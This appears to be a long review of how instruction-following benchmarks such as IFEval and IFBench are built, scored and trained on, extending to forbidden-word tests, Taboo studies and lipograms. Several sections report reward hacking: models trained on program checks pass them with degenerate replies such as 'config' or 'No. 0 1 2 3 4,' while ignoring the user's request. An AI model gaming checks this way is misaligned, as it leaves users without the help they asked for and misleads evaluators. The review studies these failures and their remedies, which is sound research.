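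*CAPITU* (2026), a test of instruction following in Brazilian Portuguese, provides some evidence of how common such errors are. People reviewed 100 of the program's verdicts and agreed with 92. In the other eight cases, the program had failed a response that a person would pass. One of these responses contained enough connectives (linking words such as "however"), but the program's word list didn't include all their valid forms. Of the 100 verdicts, 47 were fails, so about one in six fails was wrong. The reviewers overturned none of the 53 passes, and the paper concludes that its scores are lower bounds on true compliance. That is likely, but the sample is too small to be certain. If 5% of passes were wrong, a sample of 53 would still contain no errors about 7% of the time.

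*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes several cases in IFEval where the prompt itself is faulty. One prompt required the character "#" at least four times, but the checking function could count only the letters a to z. Another asked for the letter "o" at least six times, while its settings required fewer than six. A third told the model to repeat a sentence that contained commas and also to avoid commas.

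Dong and colleagues found only a few of these prompts and corrected them before building their own test on IFEval. But even a few faulty prompts matter when scores are near the maximum. In their tests, GPT-5 scored 95.9%, failing about 22 of 541 prompts, so five faulty prompts could account for a noticeable share of a strong model's failures.

### IFBench and the problem of familiar constraints

A model may also score high on IFEval because it has learned the benchmark's 25 types of constraint, without becoming better at following constraints in general. Developers know these types and can generate training examples from them. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) notes that models with as few as two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) already scored above 80%. It argues that most models had overfitted, meaning that their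 skill was largely limited to the familiar constraints.

To test this, they built IFBench, which has 58 new constraints in seven categories.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Count | Use at least a given number of different coordinating conjunctions |
| Ratio | Write two declarative sentences for every question |
| Words | Never start two consecutive words with the same letter |
| Sentence | Put more alliterative words in each sentence than in the one before |
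| Format | Nest brackets at least five levels deep |
| Custom | Tell a 26-sentence story whose sentences begin with A, B, C and so on |
| Copy | Repeat the request with its first word changed, and do not answer it |

Pyatkin and colleagues collected some constraints from users, who described what they had asked models to do, and wrote others to cover basic skills. They kept only those that a Python function could easily check. Except in the custom category, they added the constraints to unreleased user requests from WildChat, a collection of chat logs. This made it unlikely that a model had seen either the constraint or the request in training. People then checked that each constraint suited its request. The final test has 300 prompts.

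At release, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. *STAIF* (2026), which presents a training method, lists scores on both tests side by side. These are its prompt-level figures:

| Model | IFEval, strict | IFEval, loose | IFBench, strict | IFBench, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.8% | 91.2% | 38.7% | 43.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 86.4% | 90.5% | 39.7% | 43.5% |
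| Gemini 2.5 | 89.8% | 91.1% | 39.7% | 50.3% |

The choice between strict and loose scoring matters more on IFBench than it did for GPT-4 on IFEval. Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-v3.2 tie under strict scoring, but Gemini leads by almost seven points under loose scoring.

The drop between the two tests doesn't by itself prove overfitting, because Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately included difficult constraints. Even a model that had never seen either test would probably do worse at increasing alliteration with every sentence than at avoiding commas. One of their training experiments is better evidence because it changes only the numbers in a constraint. They trained some models on limits such as "at most 20 to 40 sentences" and tested them on limits of 1 to 20. These models consistently did worse on IFEval than models trained on the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test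 values worked as well as training on the test range, and often better.

IFBench scores have since risen a lot. The best result on Artificial Analysis' public leaderboard, *IFBench Benchmark*, is 83.3%, from xAI's Grok 4.3. The top score was already 82.9% in May 2026, when Ai2, the research institute that released IFBench, published results in *Why Artificial Analysis uses Ai2's IFBench instruction-following eval*. GPT-4.1 scored about 47 points lower on IFBench than on IFEval under loose scoring. The gap between the best IFBench score and GPT-5's IFEval score is now about 13 points, although this compares different models tested by different groups.

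Not every developer's models have improved as much. In Ai2's published results, recent Gemini models scored 77% to 78% and GPT-5.5 scored 75.9%, but three Claude models, including Opus 4.7, scored 54.3% to 58.6%. Opus 4.7 was still near the top of Artificial Analysis' overall ranking. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis suggested that most laboratories focus their training on coding and tool use, which does little to improve this skill, and that IFBench covers too many kinds of constraint for developers to train for easily. Some models may also prioritize the request when it conflicts with the constraint, which would lower their IFBench scores without making them less useful.

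### Full marks without an answer

A model can also score well by neglecting the request. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from DeepSeek V4 Pro. Given an IFBench request without its constraint, the model wrote a full explanation, which three judges rated 9.33 out of 10 on average. When the response also had to contain exactly five numbers, the model wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The program gave this full marks, while the judges gave it 2.00.

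Yoon and colleagues found the same pattern across current frontier models. Every model they tested answered well without constraints. Adding constraints lowered the quality of the answers, with the largest drops among the models that had the highest compliance scores.

Some of this pattern follows from the test's design. One IFBench constraint reads "Only output this sentence here, ignore all other requests." A model that obeys it complies perfectly, but a judge rating the output as an answer to the original request will give it a very low mark. Other constraints, such as requiring each word to begin with the next letter of the alphabet, rule out most good answers. The test's design doesn't account for the response from DeepSeek V4 Pro, because a full explanation can easily contain exactly five numbers.

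### Training on the program's verdict

Developers can also use program checks to train models, through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several responses to the same prompt, a program scores each one, and training makes responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The method needs no human labels, and code can produce new constrained prompts almost without limit.

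For most experiments, Pyatkin and colleagues generated 60,000 to 100,000 prompts. They used IFEval's constraints and 29 new ones that don't overlap with IFBench's. They started from an intermediate version of Tülu 3, an open model with eight billion parameters. They measured general quality with AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares a model's answers to ordinary requests with another model's answers.

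| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 |
| Tülu 3 as released | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 | 87.6 |
| After training on program checks | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 |

The improvement on IFBench shows that some of the skill carried over to constraints the model had not trained on. The gain was largest for constraints on individual words, where accuracy rose from 7.0% to 48.1%. Training on several constraints per prompt helped, even though IFBench prompts contain no more than two.

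Mathematics scores barely changed, but the AlpacaEval score fell by more than a third. The difference between compliance and usefulness was even clearer in a Qwen2.5 model that had never been trained as a chat assistant. After Pyatkin and colleagues gave it the same training, it scored 53.7 on IFBench, higher than GPT-4.1, but 1.1 on AlpacaEval.

Their example of the underlying conflict is a request for a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice. A normal recipe repeats "the", "and" and "sugar" within a few lines. Many models write the recipe anyway and break the rule, while models trained on program checks tend to keep the rule at the recipe's expense. Doing both is possible, if only just:

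> Whisk yolks with sugar, then fold in mascarpone. Dip ladyfingers into espresso, layer everything, dust cocoa over top and chill overnight.

This recipe uses 21 different words, and a cook could follow it after guessing the quantities. But a program would give the same credit to the single word "Tiramisu", which is much easier to produce. Since both earn the same reward in training, the model has no incentive to write the recipe.

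Pyatkin and colleagues call the result over-optimisation. In one example, the user asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. The constraints require at least 972 words, six highlighted sections, the word "interview" at least five times and four other keywords, including "shoulder". The trained model repeats the required keywords in bold, over and over, and never mentions flowers or prices.

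Training on program checks can reduce the quality of a model's answers even when the model already meets the constraint. Yoon and colleagues trained models in five configurations, with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Average compliance on IFBench rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while GPT-5.6 Sol's rating of answer quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. On prompts where the model met the constraints both before and after training, quality still fell by 1.26 points. Awkward constraints can't explain that fall, because the better answers from before training had met them too. For example, one user asked what a piece of code did and said that no word should appear more than five times. The original model explained the code in three sentences, while the trained model replied only "config", and both passed the check.

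The same trade-off appears in publicly downloadable models. In all three pairs of OLMo 3 models that Yoon and colleagues compared, the version after RLVR followed the constraints better but gave worse answers than the version before it. RLVR also covered other tasks, so the program checks may not explain the whole difference.

### Repairing the reward

The obvious remedy is to reward the answer as well as the constraint. Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model, which is a model trained to predict how much people would like a response. If *V* is the reward from the program and *S* is the reward model's score, the final reward *F* is:

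- *F* = *V* + 1 if *V* > 0 and *S* > 7
- *F* = *V* − 0.5 if *V* > 0 and *S* ≤ 7
- *F* = *V* if *V* ≤ 0

The threshold of 7 is roughly this reward model's average score. Suppose a response that meets the constraint earns *V* = 1. A good tiramisu recipe with no repeated words would then receive 2, and the single word "Tiramisu" would receive 0.5. An excellent recipe that repeated a word would receive nothing extra for its quality.

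This preserved most of the model's general quality, with an AlpacaEval score of 31.6 compared with 21.3 for program checks alone. However, the model scored 86.1 on IFEval and 30 on IFBench, keeping less than half of the compliance gain on the first test and about a quarter on the second.

*IFDECORATOR* (2025) describes a stricter rule, in which a model infers the user's intent and the response earns a reward only if it fulfils that intent and passes every other check. *VerIF* (2025) uses code to check length, format and keywords, and a judge for everything else.

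Yoon and colleagues wanted to avoid the cost of a second model. They start from Bayes' rule. If *x* is the request, *c* the constraints and *y* a response, then

log *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*) = log *p*(*c* | *y*, *x*) + log *p*(*y* | *x*) − log *p*(*c* | *x*)

The last term is the same for every response, so only the first two matter when comparing responses. The first concerns whether the response meets the constraints, and the program's result serves as an estimate of it. The second is the probability of the response given the request alone, which the program does not measure. A reply of "config" scores well on the first term but badly on the second, because it is a very unlikely answer to someone who asks what a piece of code does.

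Adding a reward for probability lets a model score well by repeating itself, since repetitive text is highly predictable. When Yoon and colleagues tried this on their smallest model, average responses grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens (words or parts of words), and quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Their method, CALIF, sets a target range for probability. Before training, the model answers each request once with the constraints and once without them. The first answer's average log-probability per token, given the request alone, sets the lower limit, and the second answer's sets the upper limit. During training, a response below the range gets only the program's reward, a response within it gets a bonus of 0.1 if it meets at least one constraint, and a response above it gets no reward.

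| Average of five configurations | Compliance on IFBench | Quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.0% | 4.51 |
| Program checks alone | 44.9% | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.6% | 4.59 |

CALIF improves compliance less than half as much as training on program checks alone, but some of the improvement it gives up consists of answers like "config". Yoon and colleagues also ran the models on three tests that use checklists and judges, including ComplexBench. CALIF beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training on program checks alone did so in 14.

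## Tests that forbid naming the subject

When a user asks for a poem about winter that never uses the word "winter", a test has to check both that the word is absent and that readers can tell what the poem is about. A program can confirm the first but not the second, so the test also needs a way to find out what readers understand.

### Avoiding a subject and evoking it

An instruction not to mention something can mean that the text should avoid the subject entirely or that it should evoke the subject without naming it. Suppose a man asks a model to write his aunt a birthday message without mentioning her divorce, and it writes "Enjoy having the whole house to yourself this year!" The message fails because it reminds her of the divorce, even though the word doesn't appear. If he had instead asked for a poem about winter that never mentions winter, a poem that brought the season to mind just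 as clearly would succeed.

Closeness in meaning to the subject is therefore a failure when the request is to avoid the subject altogether, and a success when the request is to evoke it without naming it. This matters for automatic scoring. Researchers often measure closeness by having a model turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculating the cosine similarity of two such lists *a* and *b*:

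similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

Texts with related meanings usually get a higher similarity value. If an evaluator compares each output with the word "winter", high similarity should lower the score for the first kind of request and raise it for the second.

An instruction not to mention something can mean avoiding the subject or conveying it without naming it. "Write to a friend whose father has died, but don't mention the death" might call for a letter about something else, or for condolences that never use the word "death". A test designer can make the intent clear by writing "avoid the subject of winter altogether" or "make winter recognisable without naming it". A report that a model "avoided the subject" in 90% of its outputs is hard to interpret unless it includes the prompt.

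A test of the second kind is a forbidden-subject test: the model must write about something without naming it.

### What counts as naming

A request can forbid anything from a single letter to an idea, and each kind of restriction needs a different detector.

| Forbidden | Example for winter | Detector | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A letter | Any "w" | Character search | Misses a lookalike from another alphabet |
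| An exact word | "winter" | String match | Misses "winters" |
| Its inflections and derivatives | "winters", "wintering", "wintry" | Stemmer or lemmatiser | Misses irregular forms, catches unrelated words |
| Synonyms and close associates | "the cold season", "hiver" | Word list | Misses anything not on the list |
| The concept | Whatever brings winter to mind | Judge or human reader | Depends on who reads it |

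A stemmer cuts the endings off words by rule, while a lemmatiser finds the dictionary form, such as "go" for "went". If the forbidden word is "winter", a standard English stemmer catches "winters" and "wintering" by reducing both to "winter", but it turns "wintry" into "wintri" and so misses a likely violation. A lemmatiser also misses it, because "wintry" is an adjective with its own dictionary entry. The evaluator has to add such words to the forbidden list by hand.

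In the party game Taboo, one player gets others to guess a target word by describing it without using the word itself or several related ones. *Playpen* (2025), which uses dialogue games to train models, includes this game. Its prompt forbids the target word, its parts and its morphological variants (forms built from the same word), and applies the same rules to a list of related words. When the target is "ordinary", the list is "common", "normal" and "plain".

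The game Taboo can't forbid the concept itself, because the other player has to guess it. Forbidding the concept makes sense only when the request is to avoid the subject altogether.

### Two scores instead of one

A forbidden-subject test needs an avoidance score, the share of outputs that don't name the subject, and a recognisability score, the share whose subject a reader can identify without having seen the request. Either score alone is easy to game, because a model can avoid naming the subject by writing nothing, or make it recognisable by writing "This poem is about winter".

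The game Taboo tests whether a player can convey a word without using it or other forbidden words. In *Clembench*'s version (2023), one model describes the target word, a second guesses it, and a program checks the description for forbidden words. If the guesser succeeds on attempt *n*, the score is 100/*n*, so a correct second guess scores 50. After three wrong guesses, the score is zero. An earlier variant in *Adversarial Language Games for Advanced Natural Language Intelligence* (2019) also checks that each sentence is grammatical and relevant to the conversation, which stops players from winning with strings of keywords.

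Whether a subject is recognisable also depends on which guesses the evaluator accepts, as with riddles. *Adaptive Originality Filtering* (2025) includes a riddle by GPT-4o that ends "It changes nothing, yet weighs more than stone." The intended answer is regret, but "guilt" fits almost as well. Parasa, Diwan and Srinivasa (2026) address this problem in *Riddle Quest* with a validator that collects every answer a riddle could point to. They found that models often guess the main answer but miss other valid ones.

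*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) provides two versions of its marking instructions. The strict version accepts one canonical answer, and the permissive version accepts any answer on a list of valid ones. For a poem about winter, the strict version might accept only "winter", while the permissive version might also accept "December" or "a snowy day". If readers score much higher under the permissive version, the poem suggests roughly the right subject without singling out the season.

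### The baseline without a prohibition

An avoidance score means little unless we know how often the model would name the subject if it were allowed to. The evaluator can measure this by giving the model the same task without the prohibition.

A ban on a common letter is a much stronger test than a ban on a rare one. An eight-line poem has perhaps 250 letters. About 12% of letters in English text are "e", so if each letter were independent of the others, the chance of a poem containing no "e" would be 0.88²⁵⁰, or about one in 80 trillion. For "z", which makes up roughly 0.07% of letters, the chance would be 84%, so a model that ignored a ban on "z" would still appear to obey it most of the time.

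If *b* is the share of outputs that break the rule when the prompt doesn't mention it, and *v* the share that break it when the prompt does, then

share of violations removed = (*b* − *v*) / *b*

If 60% of a model's ordinary winter poems contain "winter" and 6% do when the word is banned, the ban has prevented 90% of the violations. For a word that never appears in the ordinary poems, such as "xylophone", the baseline rate is zero, so this percentage can't be calculated and the test can't measure obedience.

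A second control is useful when forbidding the name also changes the writing in other ways. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) studies the writing advice "show, don't tell" with 60 scenes. A model narrated each scene freely, then with an instruction to avoid clichés, and then with an instruction to convey the emotion through the body and senses without naming it. The anti-cliché prompt helps separate the effect of the third instruction from the effect of asking for more careful prose. The study used these prompts to look for internal features linked to this style, but they would also suit a recognisability test in which readers name the emotion.

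### The Taboo study

In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) asked two small, freely downloadable models, Gemma 3 4B and gpt-oss-20b, to describe the subjects of 194 cards from an Italian edition of Taboo in at most 30 words each. They ran gpt-oss-20b with and without reasoning, which is text a model writes to work through a problem before answering. They measured how well the models avoided the forbidden words against a baseline, then had models and people guess the subjects.

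Besides the baseline, they tried three ways of enforcing the ban:

- **Prompting.** The prompt listed the forbidden words and told the model to avoid them and any word with the same root.
- **Blocking.** Software stopped the model from producing the words. One version set the probability of every matching token to zero before the model began. The other let the model finish each word, compared its stem with the forbidden ones and, if they matched, went back and made the model choose again.
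- **Steering.** The prompt didn't mention the forbidden words. Instead, Candussio and colleagues changed the model's internal activity to suppress the ideas behind them.

For steering, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features, some of which match recognisable concepts. They had Gemma read "La parola vietata è" ("The forbidden word is") followed by each forbidden word, and noted which feature responded most strongly. At each step of writing, they then replaced the internal state *h* with

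*h*′ = *h* + *α* ‖*h*‖ *d*

where *d* is the average direction of those features and *α* sets the strength and sign of the push, so that the state moves away from the forbidden concepts.

A description was valid if it contained no forbidden word, no related form and not the target itself.

| Valid descriptions | Gemma 3 4B | gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | gpt-oss-20b, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 34.0% | 24.7% | 34.0% |
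| Prompting | 91.2% | 72.2% | 97.4% |
| Blocking in advance | 98.5% | 82.5% | 92.3% |
| Blocking word by word | 96.4% | 82.0% | 87.1% |
| Steering | 55.7% | – | – |

The low baseline shows that the cards are a real test, because the models normally use the forbidden words most of the time. Prompting removed 87% of Gemma's invalid descriptions. For gpt-oss-20b, it removed 96% with reasoning and 63% without.

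Blocking didn't reach 100% because the models sometimes used the target. The prompts had not told them to avoid it, and the software blocked only the forbidden words. Without reasoning, gpt-oss-20b used the target in 17.5% of its descriptions under both kinds of blocking, compared with 12.9% in the baseline and 3.1% under prompting.

Blocking in advance can also remove harmless words. The card for "accipicchia", an exclamation of surprise, forbids the phrase "per la miseria". This phrase contains "per" ("for") and "la" ("the"), so the software blocked 2,171 tokens, including some that begin many unrelated words. Blocking word by word avoids this by checking only complete words.

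#### Guessing by models

Candussio and colleagues then showed each description to Gemma and gpt-oss-20b without the target or the forbidden words. They didn't collect a written guess. They looked at the probabilities the guesser assigned to its next token, and counted a success if the first token of the target was among the ten most likely. These are the results with Gemma as the guesser:

| Target's first token in the top ten | Described by Gemma 3 4B | Described by gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | Described by gpt-oss-20b, reasoning |
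|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 24.7% | 17.5% | 21.6% |
| Prompting | 11.3% | 18.6% | 16.5% |
| Blocking in advance | 17.5% | 24.2% | 19.6% |
| Blocking word by word | 17.0% | 24.7% | 20.6% |
| Steering | 21.1% | – | – |

With gpt-oss-20b as the guesser, no figure reached 10%.

Gemma's own descriptions became harder to guess when the prompt listed the forbidden words, but the effect was smaller under blocking or steering. Candussio and colleagues suggest that an instruction makes the model overcautious, while blocking leads it to paraphrase precisely and steering leaves useful associations intact. A simpler explanation for the steering result is that the forbidden words are usually the best clues, and 31.4% of the steered descriptions contained one exactly as it appeared on the card. Descriptions that gave away the target may also have raised the scores for blocking. Comparing how often valid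 descriptions alone were guessed correctly would resolve this.

The guessing method is also weak. The target's first token was almost never the guesser's most likely token, even when a person had written the description. The guesser may assign high probability to starting its answer with an article or a quotation mark, which would lower the score even if it had understood the description. Unrelated words can also share a first token, so some successes may be accidental.

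#### Guessing by people

Eight people read model-written descriptions for 80 of the cards, with two people seeing each card under different conditions. They identified the target 30.8% of the time. The reported percentages match these counts:

| Condition | Correct guesses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | 24 of 63 | 38.1% |
| Steering | 9 of 29 | 31.0% |
| Prompting | 15 of 64 | 23.4% |

Prompting reliably produced valid descriptions, but they were the least recognisable. This ranking is uncertain, because a difference this large between blocking and prompting would occur about 7% of the time if the two were equally good and each guess were independent.

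The same people also described cards for one another. Their partners identified 85% of the targets from carefully written descriptions and 95% from spontaneous spoken ones. The spoken figure isn't a fair comparison, because speakers could adjust their clues as the game went on. The people and the models also described different cards, but differences in card difficulty are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 85% and 38%.

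People avoided every forbidden word and related form in 97.5% of their written descriptions and 82.1% of their spoken ones. Judged only on avoiding these words, gpt-oss-20b with reasoning would look as good as a careful person.

Some of the models' failures had little to do with the ban. Candussio and colleagues marked the description as inappropriate in 25 of 160 entries. Under steering, Gemma described "semolino" (semolina) as a small, hard bump on the skin. For "falegname" (carpenter), gpt-oss-20b described the craft of woodworking, which would lead a guesser to the wrong noun. Steering also made Gemma switch out of Italian in 45% of the descriptions that people read.

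Candussio and colleagues report no human guesses for the baseline descriptions, so we can't tell how much harder the ban made the targets to recognise. A small model might describe many targets badly in 30 words even when it can use any word.

The study also can't show how well stronger models would do, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro described only ten cards, and only the two small models guessed from those descriptions. Gemma was a poor substitute for a human guesser. People identified 85% of the targets from the written descriptions, but Gemma had the right first token in its top ten for only 25% of the same descriptions. The results may also differ in other languages, where a root can have more or fewer forms to avoid than in Italian.

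### Lipograms

A lipogram is a text that avoids a particular letter. Ernest Vincent Wright wrote the novel *Gadsby* (1939), more than 50,000 words long, almost entirely without "e". He tied down the key on his typewriter, but a few e's still slipped through. Unlike a forbidden subject, a letter has no meaning to evoke, so readers don't have to guess it. But the text must still do its task, and the easiest ways to avoid a letter ruin the writing.

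Models are much worse at avoiding letters than words. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, models avoided a forbidden word 98% of the time when that was the only constraint, but a forbidden letter only 47% of the time. About 71% of the genuine violations came in the first fifth of the response. We would expect this if a model were hardly applying the rule, because the tested letters appear every few words in ordinary English. Some prompts were deliberately impossible, such as one that banned "e" but required "telephone". The models included the required word in 73% of these conflicts and never obeyed the letter ban.

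Shorter texts are easier. Calderaro, Miaschi and Dell'Orletta (2025), in *The OuLiBench Benchmark*, asked for single sentences in Italian. Four widely used models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o mini, succeeded 73% to 89% of the time, while four smaller models built for Italian succeeded 28% to 59% of the time. One of the smaller models, asked to avoid "e", wrote "Il bosco era fitto e misterioso" ("The forest was dense and mysterious"), which includes the word "e" ("and").

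#### Why tokens make letters hard to avoid

Software splits text into tokens before a model receives it, and the model handles each token as a single unit rather than as a series of letters. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) gives the example of "strawberry", which GPT-4o receives as "str", "raw" and "berry". To avoid the letter "r", the model must have learned that all three tokens contain it, because the input doesn't show how they are spelled.

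Models do learn some spelling. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) reports that the numbers representing a token at the model's input don't fully encode its letters, and that later layers reconstruct much of this information. A model writing a lipogram needs this information for every word.

Tokens may not be the whole explanation. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on finding words that satisfy rules about letters. For the Qwen models, which all split text into tokens the same way, a word's token count didn't help predict failure after controlling for its length in letters (partial correlation −0.004). This is evidence against the idea that words split into more tokens are harder. Tokenization could still make letters harder to identify in general, since even a single-token word isn't given to the model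 as separate letters.

Training on suitable examples helps only partly. According to *Most Language Models can be Poets too* (2023), models fine-tuned on text without the letter "e" still used it occasionally, but filtering out tokens containing "e" removed these errors.

#### Lipograms that pass the letter search

Filtering tokens guarantees a perfect avoidance score, but the writing can suffer. In *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024) gave Mistral 7B five tasks, such as describing elephants or explaining how to tie a tie, and banned each of the five vowels in turn. They used four methods to generate text for each of the 25 prompts. Without knowing which method had produced which text, four AI researchers rated quality from 1 to 5 and how well the text followed the intent of the ban from 1 to 3. Any text containing the banned letter automatically got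 1 for intent.

| Method | Quality | Intent |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Replace only the offending token | 3.56 | 2.32 |
| Start again from the beginning after each error | 1.72 | 2.36 |
| Go back to an earlier point where other words were likely | 4.52 | 2.84 |

When only the prompt enforced the ban, every output contained the banned letter. When software replaced only the offending token, the model had often started a word it could not finish without the banned letter. Asked to avoid "a", it wrote about scientists "investiging computionl modeles". Asked to avoid "i", it gave instructions for a "necktube" and measured it in "unches". Some outputs replaced the banned letter with a Cyrillic character that looks the same, so a simple search missed it but readers still saw the letter.

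Starting the text again avoids such misspellings, but it rarely got far within the limit of 2,000 calls to the model. One summary of the history of artificial intelligence produced this way consisted only of the words "History of Intelligence". The method still scored slightly higher for intent than replacing single tokens, which shows that a nearly empty text can score well on avoidance. Going back to an earlier point in the text worked best, because the model could choose a different word instead of misspelling the one it had started. Each text had only one rater, so the study could not measure agreement between raters.

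In *Gatsby without the 'E'*, Balasubramanian, Gokulakrishnan and colleagues (2025) rewrote *The Great Gatsby* without the letter "e". For comparison, they also deleted every "e" from the original, which gives "In my youngr and mor vulnrabl yars". This has no violations, the same as their best version from Llama 3, so they also measured meaning and grammar. Cosine similarity to the original was 0.61 for the version with deletions and 0.71 for Llama 3's. The difference in grammar was much larger, with the checker finding 29.26 mistakes in the version with deletions, 1.08 in Llama 3's and 1.19 in Fitzgerald's original.

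Even these measures miss a lot. Fitzgerald's narrator recalls his father's advice to remember that not everyone has had his advantages. In Llama 3's version, the narrator himself advises considering "how much luck you had that you had not had as much luck". Llama 3's whole text scores slightly better on grammar than Fitzgerald's, but no reader would recover the original meaning from this line.

The wording of the prompt also affects the results. When Balasubramanian and colleagues asked for a text "without using the letter e", models often deleted the letter from ordinary words. Forbidding words that contain "e" worked better, so test designers who want real words should say so in the prompt.

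### A protocol for the winter poem

The following procedure tests whether a model can write an eight-line poem about winter without naming it.

The baseline prompt is "Write an eight-line poem about winter", and the test prompt is "Write an eight-line poem that makes winter recognisable without naming it". The evaluator keeps everything else the same and collects 100 poems for each prompt. If 90 of the 100 test poems avoid naming winter, the model's true rate is probably between 83% and 94%, so a difference of two or three points between models means little. The evaluator needs to repeat the test with other subjects, such as the sea or jealousy, before drawing conclusions about models' ability in general.

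**2. The detectors run on both sets.** They first convert lookalike characters to ordinary letters. They then search the title and the lines for "winter" in any position, "wintry", and any translations that the rulings exclude. If the rulings also exclude acrostics, they check the first letters of the lines. To catch a name with spaces between its letters, they search a second copy without spaces or punctuation. A person should look at every match from this copy, because "a slow interval" contains "winter" once the spaces are removed.

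Compare the results with the baseline. If only a few baseline poems name winter, the prohibition is too easy to test with this subject.

**3. The readers haven't seen the request.** Each person reads ten short poems, no more than two of them about winter, and answers the question "What is this poem about? Give one answer." A multiple-choice question would be easier to mark, but it would show the word "winter" to people who might not have thought of it. Readers don't see poems that name winter, because those have already failed and would raise the recognisability score.

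The other poems should include some about autumn, old age and grief, also written without naming their subjects. If readers answer "winter" for a fifth of the autumn poems, a vaguely bleak poem can succeed by luck. A few winter poems written by people to the same request show how high a score is realistic.

Testing 100 poems with three readers each takes at least 150 people. A model could replace some of these readers, but only after the evaluator has checked its guesses against human guesses on a sample.

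**4. Marking the answers.** The evaluator writes the strict and permissive keys before reading any answers. A poem counts as recognised if at least two of its three readers give an answer on the strict key. The evaluator reports the permissive result beside the strict one.

**5. Apply the pass rule.** A poem passes if it is a poem of eight lines, avoids the name and is recognised. If every output is an eight-line poem, then

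pass rate = avoidance × recognisability among poems that avoid the name

Suppose 92 of 100 poems avoid naming the subject, and readers recognise the subject in 69 of those 92. Avoidance is 92%, recognisability is 75%, and the pass rate is 69%. Averaging the first two scores would give 83.5%, although only 69 poems met both requirements. A model that returned 100 blank pages would average 50% with a pass rate of zero.

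Evaluators can use the same readers to test the other kind of prohibition. They ask the model for eight-line poems about a garden that avoid the subject of winter altogether, and give the readers every poem that doesn't contain the word "winter". The readers say what each poem is about and which season, if any, it brings to mind. Every reader who answers "winter" to either question now counts against the model.

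## What makes a forbidden word hard to avoid

How hard a forbidden word is to avoid depends partly on how likely the model is to use it without the ban, and partly on habits the model acquired in training. A test designer who ignores this can conclude that a model follows instructions well when the prompts were just easy.

### Semantic pressure

Semantic pressure is the probability that a model would produce a word if nothing forbade it. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured it for one-word answers, such as "Paris" after "The capital of France is". For a forbidden word *X*,

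*P*₀ = Σᵥ *P*(*v* | prompt) × *P*(end | prompt, *v*)

The sum covers the different ways of writing *X*, such as "Paris", "paris" and "PARIS". The first factor is the probability that the answer begins with that form. The second is the probability that the word ends there, which excludes "Parisian". If "Paris" has a probability of 0.90 and the word ends there 98% of the time, and "paris" has a probability of 0.05 and the word always ends there, *P*₀ is 0.882 + 0.05, or about 0.93.

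Rana tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 2,500 prompts that each had one expected word as the answer. The prompts included idioms, facts, common sense and surreal sentences. A second model answered every candidate prompt without seeing the expected word, and Rana kept only the prompts where its answer matched. Qwen then answered each prompt 16 times with an added instruction not to use the expected word, which gave 40,000 answers.

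| Semantic pressure | Prompts | Answers containing the forbidden word |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 and above | 903 | 43.9% |

Rana also fitted a curve to the individual answers:

probability of a violation = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 *P*₀), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ)

At a pressure of 0.1, the expression in brackets is −2.67 and the curve gives about 6%. At 0.9, it is −0.47 and the curve gives about 39%. The ban still reduces use of the word at high pressure. In the top group, the model would have used the word at least 80% of the time without the ban, so the ban prevented at least 45% of the violations.

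The curve predicts averages much better than it predicts single prompts. In the top group, the model's most likely answer under the ban contained the forbidden word for 438 prompts and avoided it for 465, so high pressure alone doesn't determine whether the model uses the word. One possible reason is that only some words have a ready substitute, but Rana didn't measure this.

### Where the ban takes effect

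To find out why some bans fail, Rana measured the word's probability again with the ban in place (*P*₁) and subtracted it from *P*₀ to see how much the ban lowered the probability. Rana counted a prompt as a failure if the model's most likely answer under the ban contained the word.

| Average fall in the word's probability | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure below 0.2 | 0.02 | −0.41 |
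| Pressure of 0.8 and above | 0.90 | 0.19 |

At high pressure, the ban cut the word's probability to nearly zero when the model avoided the word, but barely lowered it when the model failed to. At low pressure, the ban raised the word's probability in the failures.

Some of this contrast follows from the definition of failure, as Rana acknowledges, because the forbidden word can't be the most likely answer unless *P*₁ is fairly high. The change of sign at low pressure nearly follows from the definition too, although Rana argues that it doesn't. If a word's probability starts below 0.2 and the word ends up as the most likely answer, its probability has almost certainly risen. It is more informative that this happened at all, in 62 of 1,004 low-pressure prompts.

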